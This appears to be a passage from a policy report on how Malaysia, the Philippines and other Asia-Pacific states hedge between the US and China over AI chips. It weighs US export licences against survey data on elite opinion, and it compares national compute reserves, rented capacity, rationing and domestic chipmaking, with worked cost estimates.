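In 2016 President Rodrigo Duterte announced in Beijing that the Philippines was separating from the United States, its ally since 1951. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, rebuilt ties with the United States after Chinese ships repeatedly confronted Filipino vessels in the South China Sea. In 2023 he gave American forces access to four more bases, for a total of nine. Three of the new bases are in northern Luzon, the part of the country closest to Taiwan. In 2026 the Philippines joined Pax Silica.

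The Philippines is not hedging by Lim and Cooper's definition, because it leaves little doubt that it shares the United States' security interests. It still does business with China. Alibaba opened its second Philippine data centre in October 2025, China Telecom took a 40% stake in the country's third mobile network, and most of the nickel ore that the Philippines exports goes to Chinese buyers. These ties are better described as ordinary commerce, though Beijing could restrict them to punish Manila.

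The Philippines also had less to lose than Malaysia by choosing a side. It had no large industry renting accelerators to Chinese companies, whereas Malaysia would risk roughly half of its data centres' business.

### What Southeast Asian elites prefer

The best evidence on opinion comes from *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), a yearly survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. It polled 2,008 people from the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in January and February. Respondents worked in business, government, research, the media, civil society or international organisations.

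Most survey respondents (55.2%) wanted ASEAN to respond to pressure from Washington and Beijing by becoming more resilient and united. Another 24.1% wanted it to keep refusing to take sides, and 14.4% wanted it to look for other partners. Only 6.3% thought it had to choose between the two.

The survey then made them choose. The table gives the share that picked China, with the rest picking the United States:

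| Respondents from | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Singapore | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Vietnam | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Philippines | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| ASEAN average | 47.7% | 52.0% |

The average gives every country equal weight, so fewer than 70 people from Timor-Leste count for as much as 246 Singaporeans. Timor-Leste was first included in the average in 2026. Without it, China's share would have been 51.4%, and Singapore alone would account for about half of the net change since 2025. The institute picked suitable respondents instead of drawing a random sample, so Singapore's large swing may partly reflect who took part.

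Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*, by one of the survey's authors, suggests that the shift reflects discomfort with the United States' unpredictability on trade and its more transactional approach to partners. More respondents trusted the United States (44.0%) than China (39.8%), so China's gain is not a sign of trust.

Respondents preferred the European Union (37.7%) and Japan (34.2%) as partners for hedging against the US-China rivalry. Either could help with trade and investment, and Southeast Asian companies could rent computing power from data centres in Japan. But neither has a company that could replace Nvidia, and both cooperate with the United States on export controls.

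The survey is good evidence that elites don't want to take sides. It is weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices to avoid it, because the question did not attach a sacrifice to any answer, and the interviews ended nine months before BIS introduced the remote-access rule.

### Is the middle position closing?

Some recent events suggest that a state can no longer hedge in AI. The argument has four steps:

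1. Advanced accelerators, unlike most goods, have very few sellers.
2. The headquarters test applies to Chinese customers even inside a neutral state.
3. The penalties fall on the host country and its companies.
4. The middle position therefore costs more each year.

Malaysia was able to give its second 5G network to Huawei because Huawei could supply all of it. Huawei is also the main alternative to the American companies in AI chips, but it produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

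The second step is also largely right. Suppose that the Chinese half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts, or 700 megawatts, all went to H100s. The November rule allows roughly one megawatt of them per data centre for Chinese companies without a licence, and Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation:

55 ÷ 700 ≈ 8%

An estimated 8% or so of the business could continue without licences, though the real share is certainly higher because many of these servers hold ordinary processors or run exempt recommender systems. Even so, Malaysia can't protect its largest Chinese tenants by declaring itself neutral.

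The third step is right about who loses money. YTL Power, whose data-centre business had rented space to Megaspeed's subsidiary, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November, Teoh reports. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor that owns no accelerators, also fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

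But it is not clear that hedging caused these losses. BIS imposed the same licence requirement on Singapore, which had joined the American bloc, and on Thailand, a US treaty ally. It chose the five countries because it feared diversion there, so Malaysia might have been listed even if it had never courted China. Hedging accounts only for the losses Malaysia would have avoided as a loyal US partner, and Singapore's experience suggests that these are small so far.

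The downsides of hedging shrank when BIS dropped the national caps in May 2025, then grew sharply in November 2026. The rewards grew too. Data centres' share of Malaysia's approved investment rose from 0.4% (RM1.25 billion) in 2021 to 43.9% (RM95.8 billion) in the first half of 2026.

The boom may have been slowing before the November rule. Of the nine-month total of RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud computing, at most RM27.7 billion came in the third quarter, compared with an average of RM47.9 billion per quarter in the first half. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a few very large projects can distort a single quarter.

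### Reasons to think it will stay open

Frequent changes in the rules give states a reason to hedge. A government that gives up Chinese partners to comply with an American rule may be unable to win them back if the rule is dropped a year later. The Asan Forum's *A Southeast Asian Perspective* argues that states keep hedging as long as they cannot predict relations between the powers, and that US policy under Trump and China's mix of investment and maritime pressure have made those relations harder to predict.

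In The Asan Forum's *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia*, Kuik argues that only open war between the two powers would leave smaller states no room to hedge. That may be true of foreign policy as a whole, but a state that controls nearly all the supply of a single product can remove most of the room to hedge over that product in peacetime. Forecasts that hedging is ending have a poor record. The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* was already asking, after the maritime disputes of the early 2010s, whether the region had moved on to balancing against China.

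Companies from both powers want Southeast Asia's land and electricity, and *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region's professed neutrality as part of its appeal. This demand gives host governments less leverage than it seems to. China has plenty of land and power, and its AI developers went to Johor largely because they could use American chips there. If they can't get licences, much of their interest will disappear. American companies want the sites too, but BIS has already exempted them from the location licence, so they have less reason to lobby for Malaysian competitors.

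Host governments can still decide who gets a grid connection, and on what terms. Malaysia could, for example, require an American cloud company to reserve part of each new data centre for local customers as a condition of connection. It would have to set that condition before the company builds, because the owner of a finished, connected data centre needs little more from the government.

Most computing also falls outside the controls. Phone networks, government databases, online shops and bank systems run mainly on ordinary processors, which a country can buy from both the United States and China without BIS's permission. This argument is strong if computing is measured by the number of machines, but weaker if it is measured by spending or future growth, because accelerators take up much of the spending on new data centres.

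The business of renting large numbers of the best American chips to Chinese companies is closing. Malaysia had more of this business than its neighbours, so it has the most to lose. A government can still keep both American and Chinese cloud services for ordinary work, buy some Chinese accelerators for public services and stay outside the blocs. The main drawback is duplication, since two AI systems need separate software and separate groups of trained engineers, and each system will be smaller than a single one would have been.

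More restrictions may follow. Wen reports that US lawmakers want to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

### Could ASEAN bargain as a group?

Southeast Asian governments would have more to offer the United States together than separately. They could keep a common register of accelerators, let inspectors from one country check data centres in another, and agree on penalties for diversion. Smugglers could then no longer avoid a strict country by moving to its neighbour. In return, ASEAN could ask BIS to give audited local operators the exemption that American companies have, and to set a deadline for licensing decisions.

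ASEAN has rarely bargained this way. Kuik (2022), in *Hedging via Institutions*, finds that its members hedge in similar ways because they feel vulnerable for similar reasons, not necessarily because they coordinate. He considers ASEAN indispensable to its members but insufficient on its own.

The members' response to American tariffs in 2025 fits that description. In April they agreed not to retaliate, and Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, sought a joint meeting with Trump. By the end of October, Malaysia and Cambodia had each signed a trade agreement with him, and Vietnam and Thailand had each accepted the outline of one. Every government had reason to fear that a neighbour would get a lower tariff first.

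Data centres create the same temptation, because a project that can't get chips in Johor may move to another member state. ASEAN also decides by consensus, and the Philippines, which BIS has not singled out, has little reason to use up its goodwill in Washington on Malaysia's behalf. In the ISEAS survey of elites, 34.7% said their main concern about ASEAN was that it is slow and ineffective, even though most respondents wanted the region to respond to pressure from the powers through ASEAN.

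A small group of ASEAN states would have a better chance of setting up a shared register than all eleven members. *A Shifting Global Order* (Tsjeng and Rajanthran, 2026) recommends that ASEAN rely more on a few states cooperating on practical tasks. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand face the same licence requirement and together host most of the region's large data centres. They could set up the register without waiting for the other seven members.

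Singapore would be the hardest of the four to keep in the group because it is already negotiating "trusted access" for its own companies. If the United States offered that before a joint deal was reached, Singapore would have little reason to wait for its neighbours. A joint offer would be much less convincing without Singapore, which has the most experienced investigators and the closest ties with Washington.

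## Insuring a small economy's computing supply

Hedging prepares a state for opposite political outcomes, while insurance limits the damage when supply stops for any reason. Malaysia's plan for a second, Chinese AI system is a hedge, because it would help if Washington cut off American chips. It would help much less in a worldwide memory shortage, since Huawei is short of memory too. A stockpile of spare accelerators would help in both cases, and a country can build one without good relations with a rival power.

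A government has to arrange backup computing in advance, because a payout from an ordinary insurance policy won't buy chips when supply has stopped. That means keeping some hardware idle, paying fees for capacity it may never use, or taking on the extra work of running more than one system.

### The three layers of compute sovereignty

Compute sovereignty is the degree to which a state can keep using computing capacity without another state's permission. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) break it into three layers: how much AI compute stands on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. A state can do well on one layer and badly on the next:

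| Data centre | Where it stands | Who owns it | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's in Malaysia | Malaysia | American company | Mostly American companies |
| Naver's in South Korea | South Korea | South Korean company | American company |
| Huawei's in China | China | Chinese company | Chinese company |

A government can inspect data centers on its own territory and can still use them if an undersea cable breaks. But a foreign owner may have to end the service if its own government orders it to. A domestic owner removes that risk but still needs replacement chips from a foreign company.

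To find out which countries have which chips, the researchers searched the customer websites of nine cloud providers (three American, three Chinese and three European) that together hold about 70% of the world market. They counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and found accelerators in 132 of them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions are in 33 countries, of which 24 have chips suited to training and nine have only chips for running finished models.

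NZ Herald, in a New York Times report on the same data, breaks the 132 down by operator:

| Home | Regions located there | Regions run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe (for location, EU countries only) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |

American chips dominate even where American companies don't. Chinese companies run 19 of these regions outside China, and all but three use Nvidia's chips.

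Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign under a test that combines location and ownership. However, the zero in the table's last row is a result of the method, because none of the nine companies came from any other country. Hawkins and her colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter in their home markets. The count leaves out thousands of accelerators held by South Korea's cloud companies, for example. It also gives a region with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with 100,000.

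*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* weights data centres by investment, which comes closer to measuring their capacity. It covers 775 projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them by value. It notes that the US government could regulate chips already installed abroad through those operators. A country that attracts American data centres therefore gains computing on its own soil but not full control over it.

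### What governments have bought

#### India

The IndiaAI Mission, India's public AI programme, has a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion), according to NeGD's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. Private companies own the chips and bid to rent them out, and the government subsidises the rent for start-ups, universities and public bodies. By March 2026 the companies had made 38,231 accelerators available at about Rs 65 an hour, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The mission had announced plans a month earlier for a total of 58,000, according to Elets eGov.

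Demand has not kept up. By August officials had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Spread over all the chips, that is about ten days' work each:

9,318,000 ÷ 38,231 ≈ 244 hours

The total probably leaves out large blocks of computing time for developers of national models, so actual use is likely higher. But an official told Business Standard that uptake in India was too low and that the companies should be able to sell their computing anywhere in the world (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

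In its latest round, for 10,000 more chips, the government will buy five years of time in advance. At Rs 115 an hour, the average winning bid in earlier rounds, that would cost:

115 × 8,760 hours × 5 years × 10,000 chips ≈ Rs 50 billion

This is about half the mission's budget. In return, India gets a firm claim on those chips during a shortage, which it may not have on chips rented to foreign customers.

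#### South Korea

Fortune compared South Korea's first plan for state accelerators, in February 2025, with the reserves of fuel and food that governments usually keep. In practice South Korea puts its chips to work at once, through domestic cloud companies. The figures for each year come from the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), MLex's *Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice selected* (2026) and Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026):

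| Budget year | Won | Accelerators | Won per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.46 trillion | 13,000, mostly B200s | 112 million |
| 2026 | 2.08 trillion | 9,704 B300s and Rubins | 214 million |
| 2027 (planned) | 3.85 trillion | 10,080 Rubins | 382 million |

The cost per chip has more than tripled, but newer chips do more work. According to Digital Today, the science ministry says its 2026 purchase equals about 19,000 B200s. That works out to 109 million won per B200 equivalent, almost the same as in 2025. The 2027 budget does look expensive, at 27.5 billion won for a rack of 72 Rubins, more than twice the investment bank Bernstein's estimate. The government says it included infrastructure and possible price rises.

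These purchases are part of a much larger deal. Nvidia (2025) announced that South Korea would add more than 260,000 of its chips, with over 50,000 for the state and most of the rest for companies such as Samsung. In November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned, Nvidia confirmed that it would still supply up to 260,000, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). Nvidia's need for South Korean memory probably helped South Korea secure the chips, and few other governments have anything comparable to offer.

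South Korea also has idle chips. Users were running only 51.8% of 10,104 state-allocated accelerators in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. Two months later, a vice-minister said the 10,000 chips from the 2025 budget had arrived and were in use, as CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) reports. Both accounts may be right if he meant that the state had allocated the chips, not that users were running them.

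#### Singapore and New Zealand

Singapore's main national AI computer has 320 H100s. In 2024 the government promised S$270 million for national supercomputing and up to S$500 million to secure AI computing for companies and public bodies. The country relies on foreign clouds for most commercial work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have cloud regions there, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, Singapore probably needs a US licence to enlarge its national computer, but the American companies don't need one to expand their computing there.

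New Zealand depends even more on foreign companies. Its national research computing service has only dozens of accelerators. Microsoft opened a cloud region in the country in December 2024 and Amazon followed in September 2025, so more computing is now located there, but domestic ownership has hardly increased.

### A worked example: one year without new chips

Suppose a country has 20,000 accelerators, each about as powerful as an H100. It retires a fifth of them every year and wants 50% more by the end of next year. Then deliveries stop for a year:

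- Chips left: 20,000 − 4,000 = 16,000
- Chips wanted: 20,000 × 1.5 = 30,000
- Gap: 30,000 − 16,000 = 14,000

At $30,000 each, enough spares to fill the gap would cost $420 million. That unit price is realistic for an H100's worth of computing. South Korea's 2026 purchase works out at about $74,000 per B200 equivalent, or roughly $32,000 per H100 equivalent, since a B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's total processing performance (TPP). Those figures include some of the cost of building and running the systems.

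The country does not lose the whole $420 million if the stoppage never comes, because it can install the spares the following year and buy a new reserve. It does lose a year of the chips' useful life. If an accelerator loses 30% of its value in a year and the money costs 5% in interest, the reserve costs:

$420 million × 35% = $147 million a year

The country could instead reserve capacity abroad. Suppose a foreign data centre charges $2.50 per chip-hour. Indian companies bid around Rs 140, or roughly $1.50, to supply H100 time under the government scheme, and officials there expect commercial rates to be higher. Using 14,000 chips for a year would then cost:

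14,000 × 8,760 × $2.50 ≈ $307 million

A data centre operator that agreed to hold the chips ready would want a fee even in years when the country did not use them. At 15% of the rent, the fee would be $46 million.

Rationing costs nothing until the stoppage, when the country has to do without 14,000 chips' worth of work. The gap would open gradually during the stoppage and close gradually afterwards, so assume that the loss adds up to one full year's work. With a one-in-ten chance of a stoppage each year, the options compare as follows:

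| Option | Normal year | Extra cost of a stoppage | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare chips | $147 million | None | $147 million |
| Reserved capacity abroad | $46 million | $307 million | $77 million |
| Rationing, if lost work is worth $2.50 per chip-hour | None | $307 million | $31 million |
| Rationing, if lost work is worth $25 per chip-hour | None | $3.07 billion | $307 million |

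Rationing is the cheapest option when the lost work is worth less than about $6 per chip-hour. Spares cost less than rationing only when that work is worth more than about $12 per chip-hour. On these numbers, spares are never cheaper than reserved capacity, so the only reason to buy them is that the foreign data centre might not deliver.

A government that rations sensibly will also drop the least valuable work first. It has 16,000 chips left for hospitals, tax offices and banks. The real question is therefore what the missing 14,000 would have been doing, and 10,000 of them are there only to meet the growth target:

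| Growth wanted | Gap | Cost of spares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,000 | $420 million |
| 20% | 8,000 | $240 million |
| None | 4,000 | $120 million |
| None, and the country keeps its old chips running | 0 | None |

The growth target determines the result, and it is also the assumption governments are most likely to get wrong. If the country used only 51.8% of its 20,000 chips, as South Korea did, about 10,400 would be in use. Use could then grow by half, to about 15,500, and still fit on the 16,000 chips left after the stoppage, so the country's idle chips would already serve as insurance.

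Another drawback of spending $147 million on a reserve is that the same money would rent about 6,700 accelerators for a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the technological frontier. A country with promising uses for AI and too few chips should probably rent accelerators before it builds a reserve.

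### Cheaper ways to narrow the gap

#### Older chips and smaller models

Keeping old accelerators is the cheapest option. The 4,000 chips due for retirement would draw about 5.6 megawatts, including cooling. That electricity would cost roughly $5 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, whereas buying 4,000 spares would cost $120 million. Some old chips will fail, and they use more electricity than new ones for the same work. But Samsung SDS still offers H100s, which first shipped in 2022, alongside new B300s in South Korea's research computing programme. A government only has to stop its agencies from selling or scrapping working chips as soon as replacements arrive.

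Open-weight models make a small number of chips go further. New Zealand's core public service has roughly 60,000 staff. Suppose that 5% of them use a model at the same moment, that each receives 20 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and that a server with eight chips produces 5,000 tokens a second in total:

60,000 × 5% × 20 ÷ 5,000 = 12 servers, or 96 chips

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $2.9 million, or under $6 million with a complete set of duplicates. The government would need to install and test the model in advance, because otherwise its staff would spend the first months of a crisis rewriting software. The chips could keep basic services running, but not a commercial AI industry.

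Training a national model is a larger undertaking, but SemiAnalysis concludes from the early results of South Korea's competition between home-grown models that a decent model may be cheaper to train than most people think. It puts the public budget for the competition at about $350 million. The lower cost would matter if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' weights.

#### More vendors

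India's scheme includes chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. This mix protects India if one company has production problems, but it offers little protection against US export controls or a disruption at TSMC, because all five companies are American and TSMC makes most of their accelerators.

Software portability is the more useful part of diversification. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer, buys from several suppliers and writes portability into its purchasing rules. A ministry that can move its applications to another company's chips within a week can use whatever capacity is available in a crisis and negotiate better terms in a normal year.

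#### Renting and sharing

Compute is easy to trade across borders, as the World Bank points out, so a small country should compare renting with building. Renting can also be quicker than buying. In March 2026 South Korea invited cloud companies to bid to supply leased accelerators, partly to cover the wait for the ones it was buying, Digital Today reports. But renting from abroad brings slower connections, exposure to foreign law and dependence on another country's politics. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud exports, so a buyer who wants a non-American provider will have few to choose from.

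A shared regional facility gives each member part-ownership instead of a contract. Europe has a working model in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with nearly 12,000 AMD accelerators. The European Union paid half of its budget of about €200 million, and a group of countries paid the rest in return for shares of computing time. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a deliberately small amount of shared compute would make countries' dependence "reversible" and their own AI rules harder for foreign companies to ignore.

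The Asia-Pacific has no equivalent of the European Union to pay half the cost or settle disputes. The host could keep the whole machine for itself in an emergency, as China did with face masks in 2020. Members would have some protection if they split the facility between two countries, each holding capacity the other needs. Sites in Australia, Japan or New Zealand would avoid the location licence that BIS now requires in Malaysia and Singapore.

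### Making chips at home: Rapidus

Japan is trying the most expensive form of insurance, a domestic factory for advanced chips. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is building it in Hokkaido to make 2-nanometre logic chips, the generation TSMC began producing in late 2025. State support had reached 2.454 trillion yen by April 2026, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026). That is roughly $15 billion, enough to buy 500,000 accelerators at $30,000 each.

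Argus reports that Rapidus aims to start mass production in the financial year that begins in April 2027 and advanced packaging a year later. It is still seeking around 1 trillion yen in private equity and more than 2 trillion yen in other private finance. TrendForce puts the total investment above 7 trillion yen and says the company does not expect an operating profit until around 2030. The Japanese government will be its largest shareholder and will hold a "golden share", which lets it veto share transfers and technical partnerships.

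Rapidus's factory could help protect Japan's chip supply if a war closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It would not free Japan from American licensing, because Rapidus uses American machines and 2-nanometre technology developed with IBM. Accelerators made there would also need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity. Rapidus has yet to prove that it can mass-produce chips at a competitive price, which Samsung and Intel have found difficult despite having far more experience.

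Japan at least starts with a strong equipment industry, chemical suppliers and large domestic customers. India has approved 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs 1.64 trillion, about 16 times the budget of its AI mission, and none of them will make leading accelerators. For Singapore or New Zealand, a factory like Rapidus's would be a poor way to protect a supply of a few thousand accelerators. They could get more protection by supplying something a chipmaker needs, although this would give them bargaining power rather than computing capacity.

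### Three shocks

The instruments perform very differently depending on why the chips stop coming. Costs here refer to the invented country unless the table says otherwise:

| Instrument | Cost | Time to arrange | US licence refusal | Taiwan blockade | Global shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare chips | $147 million a year | Up to a year or more | Strong | Strong for about a year | Strong |
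| Keeping old chips | About $5 million a year | None | Fair, if repairs continue | Fair | Fair |
| Reserved capacity abroad | $46 million a year, plus rent when used | Months | Strong | Doubtful | Strong, if signed early |
| Several American vendors | Extra software and staff | Months | None | Very little | Some |
| Open-weight or smaller models | Under $6 million for New Zealand's public service | Weeks, once the chips are in place | Fair | Fair | Fair |
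| Shared regional facility | A share of several hundred million dollars | Two years or more | Depends on the site | Fair | Fair |
| Home manufacturing | Tens of billions of dollars | Five years or more | None | Fair, if memory still arrives | Some |

A licence refusal affects one country, so there is still plenty of capacity to rent elsewhere. If BIS refused a Malaysian company's application, the company could rent accelerators in Tokyo, because the limits on large rentals apply to customers from China and a few other places. BIS could extend those limits to Malaysian customers, but that would be much more hostile than refusing a shipment.

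US rules treat a change of user inside a country as a transfer, so the Malaysian government might need American permission to hand spare chips from its reserve to a hospital. A state-owned operator that kept the chips and rented out time on them would probably avoid this problem. The government should also expect questions about the stored chips, because investigators who suspect diversion look for thousands of accelerators that are in the country but not in any data centre. Regular outside inspections would therefore be worthwhile.

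In a blockade of Taiwan, every country would want the same computing capacity at once. A foreign operator might break its contract, since a desperate customer could easily pay more than the refund or penalty the operator would owe. Governments might also intervene. The US Defense Production Act already lets the president order companies to fill priority orders first. Capacity in two or three countries is safer than in one, but domestically owned chips on a country's own soil are safer still. Even those would only help temporarily, since supply could take more than a year to recover.

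A global shortage is the most likely of the three, because it has already happened with memory in 2026. Chips keep arriving, but late and at higher prices. A reserve gains value in a shortage, and its owner can sell part of it at a profit. Reserved capacity also works well, but small buyers may find little left to reserve. *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), from ICLE, an American research centre sceptical of sovereignty rules, says that AI developers and large cloud companies have already tied up the rental market in multi-year deals. Smaller European buyers have to accept the going price, and buyers in New Zealand or Sri Lanka are unlikely to get better terms.

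Large buyers have to wait as well. In June 2026 South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expected the Rubin chips to arrive somewhat late and planned to ask Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in person for priority, Son reports. A country that orders 96 chips can't count on such a meeting. It could join its neighbours in a single order large enough to matter to a supplier, but they would have to place it before the shortage began.
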